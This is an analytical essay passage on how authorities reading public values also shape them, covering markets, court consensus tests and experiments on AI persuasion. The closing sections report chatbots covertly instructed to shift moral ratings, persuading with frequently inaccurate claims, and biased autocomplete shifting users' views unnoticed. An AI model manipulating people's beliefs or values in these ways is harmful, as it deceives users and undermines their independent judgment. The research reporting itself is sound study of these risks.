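Bond and colleagues propose a prediction market where traders buy and sell a security that pays $1 if the authority intervenes and nothing otherwise. If the security costs 50 cents and the firm's price is $115 million, the price includes half of the $20 million gain from intervention, so the firm is worth $105 million without it. If the security costs $1, the firm is worth $95 million. In their model, the board can learn what it needs from the two prices, however poor its own information is, as long as everyone can verify whether it intervened. For monetary policy, futures on the Fed's main interest rate already serve this purpose.

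Bernanke (2004), in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, explains that the prices of such futures include a risk premium, which varies over time and can make the prices misleading beyond about six months. He still thought them useful for checking whether the Fed had made itself understood. But he warned that if the Fed tried to meet the expectations it found in these prices, the strategy would quickly degenerate into "a hall of mirrors".

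Central banks also compare market signals with other evidence. In a speech (Federal Reserve, 2020), Richard Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, described combining signals from models, surveys and markets, which he noted are often correlated. They may be correlated because they all reflect the same economy, but if survey respondents have absorbed the same story as traders, agreement between surveys and markets adds little evidence.

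### What market data show

It is hard to show that the reflection problem has much effect in practice, because nobody observes the bets traders would have placed if they had ignored the central bank. Morris and Shin called their own argument "conjectural and speculative" in an earlier paper, *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*.

Some of their evidence supports Samuelson's story about the money figures. In October 1979 the Fed began to put more emphasis on money growth. Over the next three years, the variance of short-term interest rate changes in the hour and a half around each weekly announcement was more than thirty times as high as in the previous two years. Interest rates were generally more volatile in that period, so the Fed's new emphasis probably explains only part of the increase.

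The economist George Perry found that two official employment surveys track the American labour market about equally well. Financial markets nevertheless respond much more to the one the Fed is known to prefer. A trader who cared only about the economy would have little reason to favour that survey, though it doesn't follow that traders neglect their private knowledge.

Morris and Shin's 2018 paper discusses inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate is a common measure of expected inflation. It moved in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. Perhaps traders knew that central banks were watching the swap rate, expected easier policy whenever it fell, and so bought bonds, which pushed yields down too. But low bond yields may also have made the fixed payments on swaps more attractive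 to investors who wanted a steady income. Morris and Shin leave open which explanation is right.

Stable expectations are similarly ambiguous. Morris and Shin cite research on five countries with official inflation targets, where forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead no longer responded to recent inflation. They warn that such forecasts reveal little about changes in the economy. That is a problem for a central bank looking for information, but the stability of the forecasts may also mean that the bank has succeeded, since 2% is the right forecast if the bank will keep inflation at 2%.

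### Asking people for their views

People often rely on an authority's own statements as a public signal, and making those statements more accurate can make the authority's own reading less accurate. In the numerical example, with λ fixed at 0.63, raising the precision of the public signal from 0.25 to 1 increases the bank's error from 0.24 to 0.27, because traders follow the signal more closely and the market reflects less of their private knowledge. Raising the precision further, to 4, reduces the error to 0.21, because the signal they follow is now accurate enough to outweigh that loss.

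The same thing can happen without a market. John Maynard Keynes compared investors to the readers of a newspaper that printed 100 photographs and offered a prize for picking the six faces closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win will pick the faces she expects others to pick. Morris and Shin imagine that a widely followed authority then announces its own favourites. Every reader knows the others have heard the announcement too, so the votes will cluster around those favourites and reveal little about which faces the readers find pretty. This might get worse if the authority were a better judge of faces, since readers would have more reason to expect others to follow it.

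Government consultations can go wrong when respondents anticipate the decision instead of giving their own view. Suppose a health ministry publishes a draft limit of eight weeks on waiting times and asks hospital managers what limit would be reasonable. Most privately think twelve. But they will have to plan for whatever limit the ministry adopts, and nobody wants to look out of touch, so most answer eight or nine. The ministry adopts eight weeks and reports broad support for it.

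The managers all still hold their original opinions, but instead of reporting them, they accurately predicted what the ministry would do. The ministry might have learned about the twelve weeks if it had asked before publishing a draft, or if the managers had stood to gain nothing by agreeing with it.

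## Courts that read society's standards and also change them

The US Supreme Court counts state laws to find out which punishments the country considers cruel. A legislature that expects the Court to strike down a law may not bother to pass it, and the Court may then treat the law's absence as a sign that the public opposes it.

### How the American test works

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" but does not define them. *Eighth Amendment Stare Decisis* (2025), a law review article, traces the modern approach to a 1910 case about a man sentenced to fifteen years' hard labour for forgery. The Supreme Court threw out the sentence and wrote that a constitutional principle must be able to cover more than the particular evil that prompted it. In 1958, in the case of a soldier who had lost his citizenship for deserting for a day, Chief Justice Earl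 Warren wrote that the Amendment's meaning depends on the "evolving standards of decency" that mark a maturing society's progress. *Textualism and the Eighth Amendment*, a critical history by Hardiman, a federal judge, notes that the Supreme Court did not mention the phrase again for ten years. It later became the controlling test.

Under the test, the justices first look for a national consensus, mainly by counting state laws but also by considering jury sentences and executions. They then judge for themselves whether the punishment is proportionate.

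Courts can choose which states to count. In Atkins v. Virginia (2002), the Court found a consensus against executing people with intellectual disabilities because 30 states prohibited it and 20 allowed it. But 12 of the 30 had no death penalty. Of the 38 states that had one, only 18, slightly less than half, made an exception for intellectual disability. The Court's majority also relied on the direction of change, since 18 states had passed such laws between 1986 and 2001.

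### Kennedy v. Louisiana

A Louisiana jury sentenced Patrick Kennedy to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter, who survived. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008). It held that the Constitution bars the death penalty for raping a child if the offender neither killed the child nor intended to.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority. American states and the federal government had executed 455 people for rape between 1930 and 1964, and none after that. By 2008, 36 states had the death penalty and six of them allowed it for child rape. Louisiana had reintroduced it for that crime in 1995, and Georgia, Montana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas had followed. Only Louisiana had sentenced anyone to death under such a law, and it had done so twice. The majority concluded that there was a consensus against the death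 penalty for child rape.

At the second step, the majority accepted that a child's suffering could be worse than a sudden death, but held that no crime against an individual compares with murder in "severity and irrevocability". It also worried that children's testimony could be unreliable, and that a possible death sentence might discourage families from reporting a relative or give a rapist a reason to kill the only witness.

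The count mistakenly omitted military law, which also allowed the death penalty for rape. The justices had missed this, and none of the briefs had mentioned it. When Louisiana asked for a rehearing, the U.S. Supreme Court refused, saying that the case was about civilians and that its earlier counts had left out military law too. This was a reasonable answer, but it suggests that the count was less decisive than the opinion had made it sound.

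### Whether the Court had silenced the legislatures

Justice Samuel Alito raised a more serious objection in his dissent. In Coker v. Georgia (1977), the Court had banned the death penalty for raping an adult woman. Four justices explained the ban in terms that seemed to cover every rape, writing, "The murderer kills; the rapist, if no more than that, does not." Such remarks are dicta, statements that go further than the case requires and do not bind later courts, but Alito argued that legislators had taken them seriously. A new death penalty law is expensive to draft, pass and defend, so few legislators would want one that the Supreme Court seemed certain to strike down. If they held back for that reason, the absence of new laws was not evidence of their values or their voters'.

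He contrasted this with Atkins. In 1989 the Court had allowed states to execute people with intellectual disabilities, so later legislators knew that a law permitting or banning these executions would stand. Their laws therefore reflected a real preference.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that it saw little evidence of such an effect. Louisiana had offered no reliable data, and the justices refused to speculate about legislators' motives. They added that the state courts that had faced the precise question agreed that Coker had not settled it.

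If the effect were real, this evidence would tend to be missing, because a legislator who decides that a bill is hopeless and never drafts it leaves nothing for a researcher to find. Alito's own examples are documented, but they are weak evidence of the effect. Opponents in Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas had argued that the courts would strike down the laws, but all three states passed them anyway. He also mentioned bills that had recently failed in Colorado and Tennessee, but the reported reason was cost.

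Florida is the clearest case. Its law still allowed the death penalty for child rape, but the state's supreme court had struck the penalty down in 1981, saying that the reasoning in Coker compelled it to. The 2008 majority therefore counted Florida among the states without the penalty, which means that in at least one state it was counting an effect of the Court's own earlier opinion.

One state would not have changed the result. Coker would have had to deter 14 legislatures to account for the difference between the 44 states without the penalty and the 30 that had been enough in Atkins. Only 30 of the 44 had a death penalty they could have extended, so almost half of those would have had to hold back because of Coker. That seems unlikely but not absurd. The majority was probably right that most states had no such law for other reasons, but wrong to treat the lack of evidence as nearly ruling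 out the effect.

### Part judge and part maker

The majority then raised a broader criticism against itself, that ruling the penalty unconstitutional would make it harder for a consensus in favour of the penalty to develop later. The Court would become "part judge and part the maker of that which it judges".

The majority did not deny this, but replied that the criticism overlooks the meaning of "evolving standards of decency", a principle that requires restraint in using the death penalty. On this view, society is supposed to mature towards leniency, so a ruling that blocks movement towards harsher punishment does no harm.

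This reply is coherent as a moral position, but it justifies only the justices' use of their own judgment, not their count of the states. Someone who thinks executing people for anything short of murder is wrong will not mind that a ruling makes such executions less likely. But if the principle requires restraint whatever the states do, the justices didn't need to know what the states were doing, and they rested their decision on "both" consensus and their own judgment.

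The two possible rulings also affect later evidence very differently. If the Court allows a punishment, states remain free to keep or abolish it, and the Court can learn from their choices. That is how it came to reverse its 1989 decisions on intellectual disability and on offenders under 18. If the Court forbids a punishment, executions stop everywhere, juries no longer impose the sentence, and any state law authorising it is only symbolic until the Court changes its mind. A mistaken ruling against a punishment is therefore much harder to detect than a mistaken ruling in its favour.

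*Eighth Amendment Stare Decisis* defends this asymmetry, arguing that precedent in this area should move only in a less punitive direction. It argues that this respects the majority because the Court acts only after many states have abandoned a punishment. But those states' decisions show only that a consensus existed when the Court ruled, not that it still exists twenty years later. Mascetti (2026), in *Evolving Standards Under Pressure*, objects that the test assumes a confidence in moral progress that may be unwarranted.

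### Laws written for the Court to read

For fifteen years after 2008, no state passed a new law of this kind. Florida did so in 2023, Tennessee in 2024, Idaho, Oklahoma and Arkansas in 2025, and Alabama and Mississippi in 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty for Child Sexual Abuse that Does Not Result in Death*. (Oklahoma already had the penalty for repeat offenders and extended it to first offences.)

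Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that he did not believe the current Court would uphold its precedent, and that the state's law set up a way to challenge it. The Florida Senate's official summary (2023) records the legislature's view that the Court had decided Kennedy wrongly. The sponsor of Alabama's bill told reporters he hoped a test case would reach the Supreme Court if enough states passed similar laws (Newsday, 2026).

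Mississippi's law names Kennedy and directs courts to apply the death penalty regardless. A state representative said the White House had suggested the bill as part of a national effort to have the ruling reconsidered, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *At Suggestion of the Trump Administration Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery* (2026). The law also states that such crimes "violate all standards of decency held by civilized society", wording close to the Court's own.

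These laws are still some evidence of what people want. Alabama's Senate passed its bill by 33 votes to 1, and politicians rarely vote so overwhelmingly for something their voters hate. But a vote for such a law also commits a legislator to little. Mississippi's law provides that if the Supreme Court keeps its precedent, anyone sentenced to death will automatically receive life without parole instead, so a legislator can support it without being sure that the state should execute anyone.

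The timing suggests that legislators were responding to the Court. Seven laws passed in about three years after none in fifteen, and no obvious change in public morals in 2023 would explain them. But by then all five justices in the 2008 majority had left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remained, as the ABA Journal's *Florida cases seeking death penalty for child sex abuse could test precedent* points out.

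This supports Alito's general claim that legislators anticipate the Court. It also makes the new laws weaker evidence for his side, because anyone who accepts that legislators' silence before 2008 proved little has the same reason to discount their activity since 2023. The reflection problem that arises with bond traders also arises here, because legislators hold back when they expect a hostile Court and come forward when they expect a friendly one, perhaps without any change in their values.

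Officials are already citing the laws as independent evidence. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Liz Murrill supports the death penalty for child rapists* describes a letter in which 20 attorneys general argue that the legislation since Kennedy shows there is no true national consensus against the penalty. In the summer of 2026, Joshua Divine, a federal trial judge in Missouri, wrote an opinion claiming that precedent does not bar capital punishment for sexual offences against children. Vega (2026) reports in *Judge tests 'evolving standards of decency' doctrine* that he pointed to at least six recent state laws. The defendant had pleaded guilty to receiving sexual abuse material and was not facing the death penalty. Lawyers found the order extremely unusual, according to St. Louis Magazine's *Federal judge says people with child porn could get the death penalty*.

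Even taken at face value, the new laws do not show a consensus in favour of the penalty. If the other five states from 2008 still have their old laws, 12 states now authorise it and 38 do not. In Atkins, 30 states prohibiting a penalty were enough for the Court to find a consensus against it. The case for change would have to rest on the trend, which a coordinated campaign can produce more easily than the rest of the evidence.

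Jury verdicts might be more informative, because jurors decide about a real person and probably think less about Supreme Court strategy, but so far they have provided little evidence. In the first Florida case in which prosecutors sought death, the defendant pleaded guilty and received life in prison. Florida prosecutors have since announced that they will seek death in several more cases, including one in Seminole County described in WFTV's *Prosecutors seek death penalty in Sanford child sex abuse case* (2026). Future verdicts in Mississippi will be harder to interpret because the new law requires only eight of twelve jurors for a death sentence, whereas the state's other capital crimes require all twelve.

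### The turn towards history

The Court may stop using the test before any of these cases reaches it. In Bucklew v. Precythe (2019), a Missouri prisoner's challenge to lethal injection, the majority relied heavily on what people at the founding would have considered cruel. In City of Grants Pass v. Johnson (2024), the Court upheld fines and jail terms for sleeping in public places, again relying on a historical reading of the clause. Metze, a law professor, argues that the conservative majority no longer sees any reason to use evolving standards.

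In Hamm v. Smith, Alabama asked the Supreme Court to reconsider how courts should judge a prisoner's intellectual disability. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices seemed united in treating Atkins as the starting point, and only Alito mentioned evolving standards, once, in more than two hours of argument. In May 2026 the Court announced that it would not decide the case, as Vox reported in *The Supreme Court hands a rare victory to a death row inmate* (2026).

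A historical test would break the loop, since no legislature can change what people thought in 1791, but it would no longer measure present values. Many states punished rape with death in the eighteenth century, so the new laws might well survive such a test, but that would not show whether Americans today find them cruel.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, has favored living readings more. In Tyrer v. United Kingdom (1978), a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man had received a criminal sentence of three strokes of the birch. The judges called the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument", to be interpreted in the light of present-day conditions, and found the punishment degrading. The island's government argued that local people supported birching. The judges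 replied that people might support it because they thought it deterred crime, and that a punishment can be degrading even if it is an effective deterrent.

The judges take the standard from European consensus rather than from opinion in the country concerned, and they look for that consensus mostly in the laws of the member states. Where states broadly agree, the judges tend to leave a government less freedom to differ, which they call a narrower margin of appreciation.

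The European Court of Human Rights does not apply the consensus test mechanically. In a 2002 case about legal recognition for transgender people, it gave less weight to the lack of a common European approach than to a continuing international trend. In A, B and C v. Ireland (2010), it found that most member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, yet left Ireland's restrictions largely in place. The legal scholar Martenet counted how often consensus shaped the content of a right and found that it rarely did. If so, the feedback between the court's rulings and national laws is weaker than the court's language about consensus suggests, because states have less reason to try to influence a count that seldom decides cases.

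The loop does exist, though, as the cases on same-sex partnerships show. In 2010 the judges declined to require legal recognition of same-sex couples, noting that a majority of states did not yet provide it. By 2015, 24 of the 47 states then in the system did, and the judges ruled against Italy for offering such couples no legal recognition. Italy introduced civil unions the next year. Greece had lost a related case in 2013 and changed its law in 2015. When the judges ruled against Russia in 2023, they counted 30 states that recognised same-sex couples, including Italy and Greece.

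In this case, removing Italy and Greece from the count partly corrects for the judges' influence and leaves 28 states, still a majority. But other governments may have acted because they saw Italy lose and wanted to avoid a similar ruling.

Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten tested for that kind of indirect influence in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014). They matched the Court's judgments on LGBT rights with changes in national law across the Council of Europe. A judgment against one country made other countries substantially more likely to change their laws too. The effect was especially large where public acceptance of sexual minorities was low, provided that national courts could use the European precedent to strike down domestic laws or that the government was not ideologically opposed.

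The judges may tend to rule for an applicant when the law is already moving that way, in which case later reforms would have happened regardless. The pattern of the results is some evidence against this. A general liberal trend should appear most strongly in countries where the public was already sympathetic, but the judgments seem to have made the most difference elsewhere. If Helfer and Voeten are right, the laws that the judges count are partly the product of their own earlier judgments, and those laws are least reliable as a guide to local opinion in the countries where the judgments had the most effect.

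A court's restraint can preserve the evidence of what the public thinks, as it did in the American cases of 1989. In 2010 the Strasbourg court left Ireland's abortion law mostly alone, so the Irish public's later views were not simply a response to a court order. In 2018 about two-thirds of Irish voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The court's restraint harmed the women who lived under the law for those eight years.

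### Do rulings change what people think?

A ruling can change laws without changing anyone's mind. Whether courts also change the values behind those laws matters a great deal for a living reading.

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage throughout the country. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017) reports an experiment in which Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck told some participants, before the ruling, that a favourable decision was likely. Those participants thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and became somewhat more supportive themselves.

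They then followed 1,063 people through five waves of surveys before and after the real decision. After the Court ruled, people believed public support had increased, but their own attitudes did not change. Separate survey data showed the same pattern. The panel is better evidence about an actual ruling, but it had no comparison group because everyone in the country heard the news at once.

In the short run, the ruling seems to have changed people's expectations but not what they want, the distinction drawn earlier. An authority that asked people for their own opinions would have found no effect, while one that watched how they behaved in public might have found quite a large one, because people often act on what they think others approve of. Beliefs about what others approve of can also gradually affect what people say, what they teach their children and eventually what they value, so a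 panel study that ends soon after a ruling can't show that the ruling will leave people's values unchanged.

*Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias* (2019), by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, covers a longer period, using about a million responses collected over twelve years from people who took online tests and answered questions about their feelings towards gay people. Bias was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell faster afterwards. But in states that had never legalised it themselves, bias increased after the Supreme Court imposed it in 2015.

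These data come from volunteers, and states chose when to legalise, perhaps when opinion was about to shift anyway. Still, the contrast between the two groups of states suggests that people may take a law as a sign of what their neighbours think when their own state passes it, but resent the same law when it comes from outside.

Political scientists use the term backlash for this last reaction, in which people move away from a position because an authority has adopted it. It seems to be less common than commentators assume. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), by Benjamin Bishin and colleagues, used online experiments, natural experiments and large surveys about same-sex marriage, and found no backlash among the general public or among groups disposed to dislike gay people. This result is hard to reconcile completely with the rise in bias after 2015, though the two studies measured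 different things at different times.

### The public as a thermostat

Opinion can also appear to move against a policy when nobody has changed their mind. Christopher Wlezien explained how in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). His model distinguishes the amount of a policy that people would ideally like from whether they want more or less of it than they have now:

relative preference = preferred level − actual level

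Suppose that citizens' preferred levels of spending on a programme are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the government raises spending from 40 to 60, the share of citizens who want more falls from 60% to 40%. A pollster who asks whether the government should spend more will report that drop, even though no citizen's preferred level has changed.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending, and the results fit it. Public demand for more spending fell when the government spent more on defence or on a range of social programmes, and rose when it spent less.

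A court can misread the public if it overlooks the effect of its own rulings. In June 1972, in Furman v. Georgia, the US Supreme Court struck down nearly every death penalty law in the country. Gallup had found 50% of Americans in favour of the death penalty for murder that March, and found 57% in November. By 1976 at least 35 states had passed new laws. The Court then restored the death penalty in Gregg v. Georgia, and the lead opinion described the legislative response to Furman as the "most marked indication" of society's endorsement. But the Court had provoked that response, and some of it may have come from people who were content with a rarely used death penalty and objected only when the Court removed it.

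To tell a thermostat from a backlash, pollsters have to ask people what they think the law should be, not only which direction they want it to move. Polls around the US Supreme Court's June 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion show the difference. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who called themselves "pro-choice" rose from 49% in 2021 to 55% in May 2022, just after a draft of the decision had leaked. But in Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said abortion should be legal in all or most cases was 61% in March 2022 and 62% in early July, after the ruling. It seems that more people took a side against the Court, while their views of what the law should be hardly changed.

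This kind of resistance is useful to anyone trying to read public values, because people who push back against a policy must still have their own standard for judging it. When opinion moves in the same direction as a policy, the cause is less clear. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 60% in 2015, the year of the Court's ruling, to 71% in 2022. Support had been rising for about twenty years before the ruling, so the polls alone cannot show how much of the later increase the Court caused.

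## Evidence that AI systems shift the values people express

Researchers can study AI's influence on opinion more easily than that of court rulings because they can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. Their experiments leave little doubt that AI can change the opinions people report. There is much less evidence that these changes last, or that they extend beyond views on particular policies to people's values.

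### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

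*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that written AI messages also shifted attitudes without any conversation, even on polarised policies such as a carbon tax. Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over generic ones. The advantage of chat in Hackenburg's British experiments was only three or four points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

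The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 experiments made the most factual claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. This suggests that many participants changed their beliefs about the facts rather than their values. Someone who starts supporting a policy after hearing that it saves lives may care about lives as much as before. But the claims were often wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An authority that infers public values from support for policies could therefore mistake the effect of false information for a change in values.

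In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, AI moved people by about 13 points and the debaters moved them by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The debaters didn't improve significantly after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed.

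Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, but the effect was undetectable four and a half months later.

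So one short conversation still has a small effect after most of a year. With daily conversations over twenty years, the effects might accumulate or level off, or people might learn to resist them. These participants also went back to their usual friends and newspapers after the experiment, which presumably helped pull their opinions back. Citizens whose schools and news came from the same AI would have fewer such influences.

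The experiments also provide little evidence about far more capable systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model trained with ten times the computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive, less than the 3.5-point gap they found between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Both figures come from paid volunteers typing to chatbots, and a superintelligent AI might find methods of persuasion that no current model uses.

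Distrust may limit the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when it seemed politically biased.

### Writing assistants

Autocomplete is a less conspicuous influence than a chatbot that argues for a policy. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University asked people to write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested next words biased towards one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the research, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. The attitudes people expressed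 in a survey after the task moved towards the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of the bias.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions shifted users' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with a control group. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so using the AI's sentences can't be what changed their minds. Reading the suggestions, or having to reject them, was apparently enough. Because the survey followed the writing task, it can't show how long the shift lasted.

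### Two experiments on moral values

Views on the death penalty are closer to values than views on housing policy are, but they are still opinions about a single issue. Two experiments from 2026 tried to measure something deeper, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether the effects last.

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they chatted with an AI for five minutes. In four of the chats, the AI discussed the act, with secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. The other four were about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

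Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave their AI no such goal. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for strangers facing three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before writing advice on the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The conversations shifted people towards "personal focus", giving more weight to values such as achievement and independence relative to values such as tradition and concern for others.

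| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's instructions | Push the rating up or down without saying so | Help the person think and recommend nothing |
| Comparison | Chats on unrelated subjects | AI-written text on the same dilemma |
| Outcome | Rating of the act under discussion (1–9) | Priorities among general values (1–6) |
| Immediate shift | 0.5 points more lenient, or 1.25 points stricter | 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal focus, relative to the comparison group |
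| Later shift | 0.7 points more lenient, or 1.5 points stricter, after about two weeks | Close to zero by the next dilemma, in the same session |

The results probably differ in part because the experiments measured different things. The Hong Kong participants rated the same act three times, and two weeks later they may have remembered the arguments about it or their last answer. Someone can decide that the teacher with the ruler was not so bad without changing any general value. Even the participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not change in a consistent, lasting way. The Americans answered different questions each time, and a new dilemma had given them something else to think about before the last questionnaire.

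The AI's purpose probably mattered too. The Hong Kong chatbot spent five minutes pushing one judgment in one direction, while the American participants' discussion raised considerations on both sides.

The American comparison group had read AI-written text about the dilemma, so the experiment measured only what conversation added, and AI's total influence may have been larger. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from extra time to think.

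Teng and colleagues also had to separate persuasion from regression to the mean in the Hong Kong study. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so this drift would look like persuasion. The researchers compared these acts with acts that had similar starting ratings but came from the unrelated chats. Over the five minutes of the chat, only the ratings that the AI had tried to change moved, so the immediate effect looks real.

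Whether the effect lasts is less certain. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the comparison condition also fell, while the ratings the AI had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers took this stability as a sign of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two conditions narrowed. Their overall index shows a difference after two weeks, but it is barely significant (p = 0.043). The index also counts drift towards the middle as persuasion in one condition but lets upward and downward drift cancel out in the other. A larger experiment that randomized the direction of persuasion would settle this question.

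The American experiment can't rule out a small lasting effect either, because with 50 people in each group it could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.2 points. On present evidence, AI can change specific moral judgments, perhaps for weeks, and can briefly change which general values people put first, but neither experiment shows a lasting change in general values.

### Lock-in across a whole population

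AI companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and some of those people have talked to earlier models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop reduces the diversity of people's beliefs and values and may eventually entrench false beliefs. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and observational data.

In the mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes independent observations and tells the AI their estimate. The AI combines the estimates and reports the result, which each person treats as new evidence even though it already includes their own opinion. Suppose there are 100 people, the AI gives each person's estimate a weight of 0.1, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of 0.1. One unit of evidence from each person becomes 100 × 0.1 = 10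 units in the AI's report, and 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit when it returns to each person, so people count the old evidence again at full strength.

The general condition for lock-in is

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

If both levels of trust are 0.2, the product is 4. Old evidence then returns four times as strong after each round trip and soon outweighs new evidence, so the group becomes increasingly certain of an answer that is wrong because of chance errors in the early observations. If both are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old evidence weakens with each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

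The condition for lock-in looks easy to meet in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Fact-checking also works against lock-in. The model is about a number that has a correct answer. Where values have no correct answer, the corresponding worry is that people's values become more alike.

In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which could see everyone's opinions. On each of four topics from an online debating forum, the simulated opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. No human took part, so the result may reflect how that language model revises a statement when it is told to trust an authority.

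*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a different form of lock-in. Each simulated person has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of their values and pulls them towards it. If circumstances change and the assistant is slow to update its estimate, it holds the person to values that no longer fit. The simulation assumes the strength of this pull, so it cannot show whether real assistants have this effect.

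The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell during the year in messages to GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

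The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different tasks, and a student who asks for an essay on justice is not reporting a belief about justice. The data justify further study but are only weak evidence that anyone's values changed.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the feedback loop itself, though for a simple judgment and not for values. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. An algorithm trained on earlier participants' slightly biased answers then gave its own answer to new participants. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time, and working with the algorithm made their judgments more biased. To test the same loop for values, researchers would have to train a model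 on people's values, let it talk to them, retrain it on the results and repeat, with a comparison group that never used the model.

### AI interviewers

When an AI interviews people about their values, the interview may change their answers. An authority that wants to know what millions of people value might well use AI interviewers, because they can ask follow-up questions, unlike a questionnaire, and are much cheaper than human interviewers.

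Rahman and colleagues raise this possibility. Before their experiment's AI conversations, the average participant in every group put social values slightly ahead of personal ones. Immediately afterward, the average participant in all three chatbot groups put personal values first. The comparison group also shifted slightly toward personal values, so the conversations do not explain the whole change. Still, an authority that measured values at that point would have got the order wrong. The AI in this experiment was helping people think through a dilemma, and one that only asked questions might have less effect.

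A single AI that conducts every interview may influence answers in the same direction each time, and interviewing more people would not solve that problem. Human interviewers influence answers too, but different interviewers probably lean in different directions, so some of their influence cancels out in a large survey. Using several AIs may not help much, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction. If an authority used all three and they agreed, it might wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

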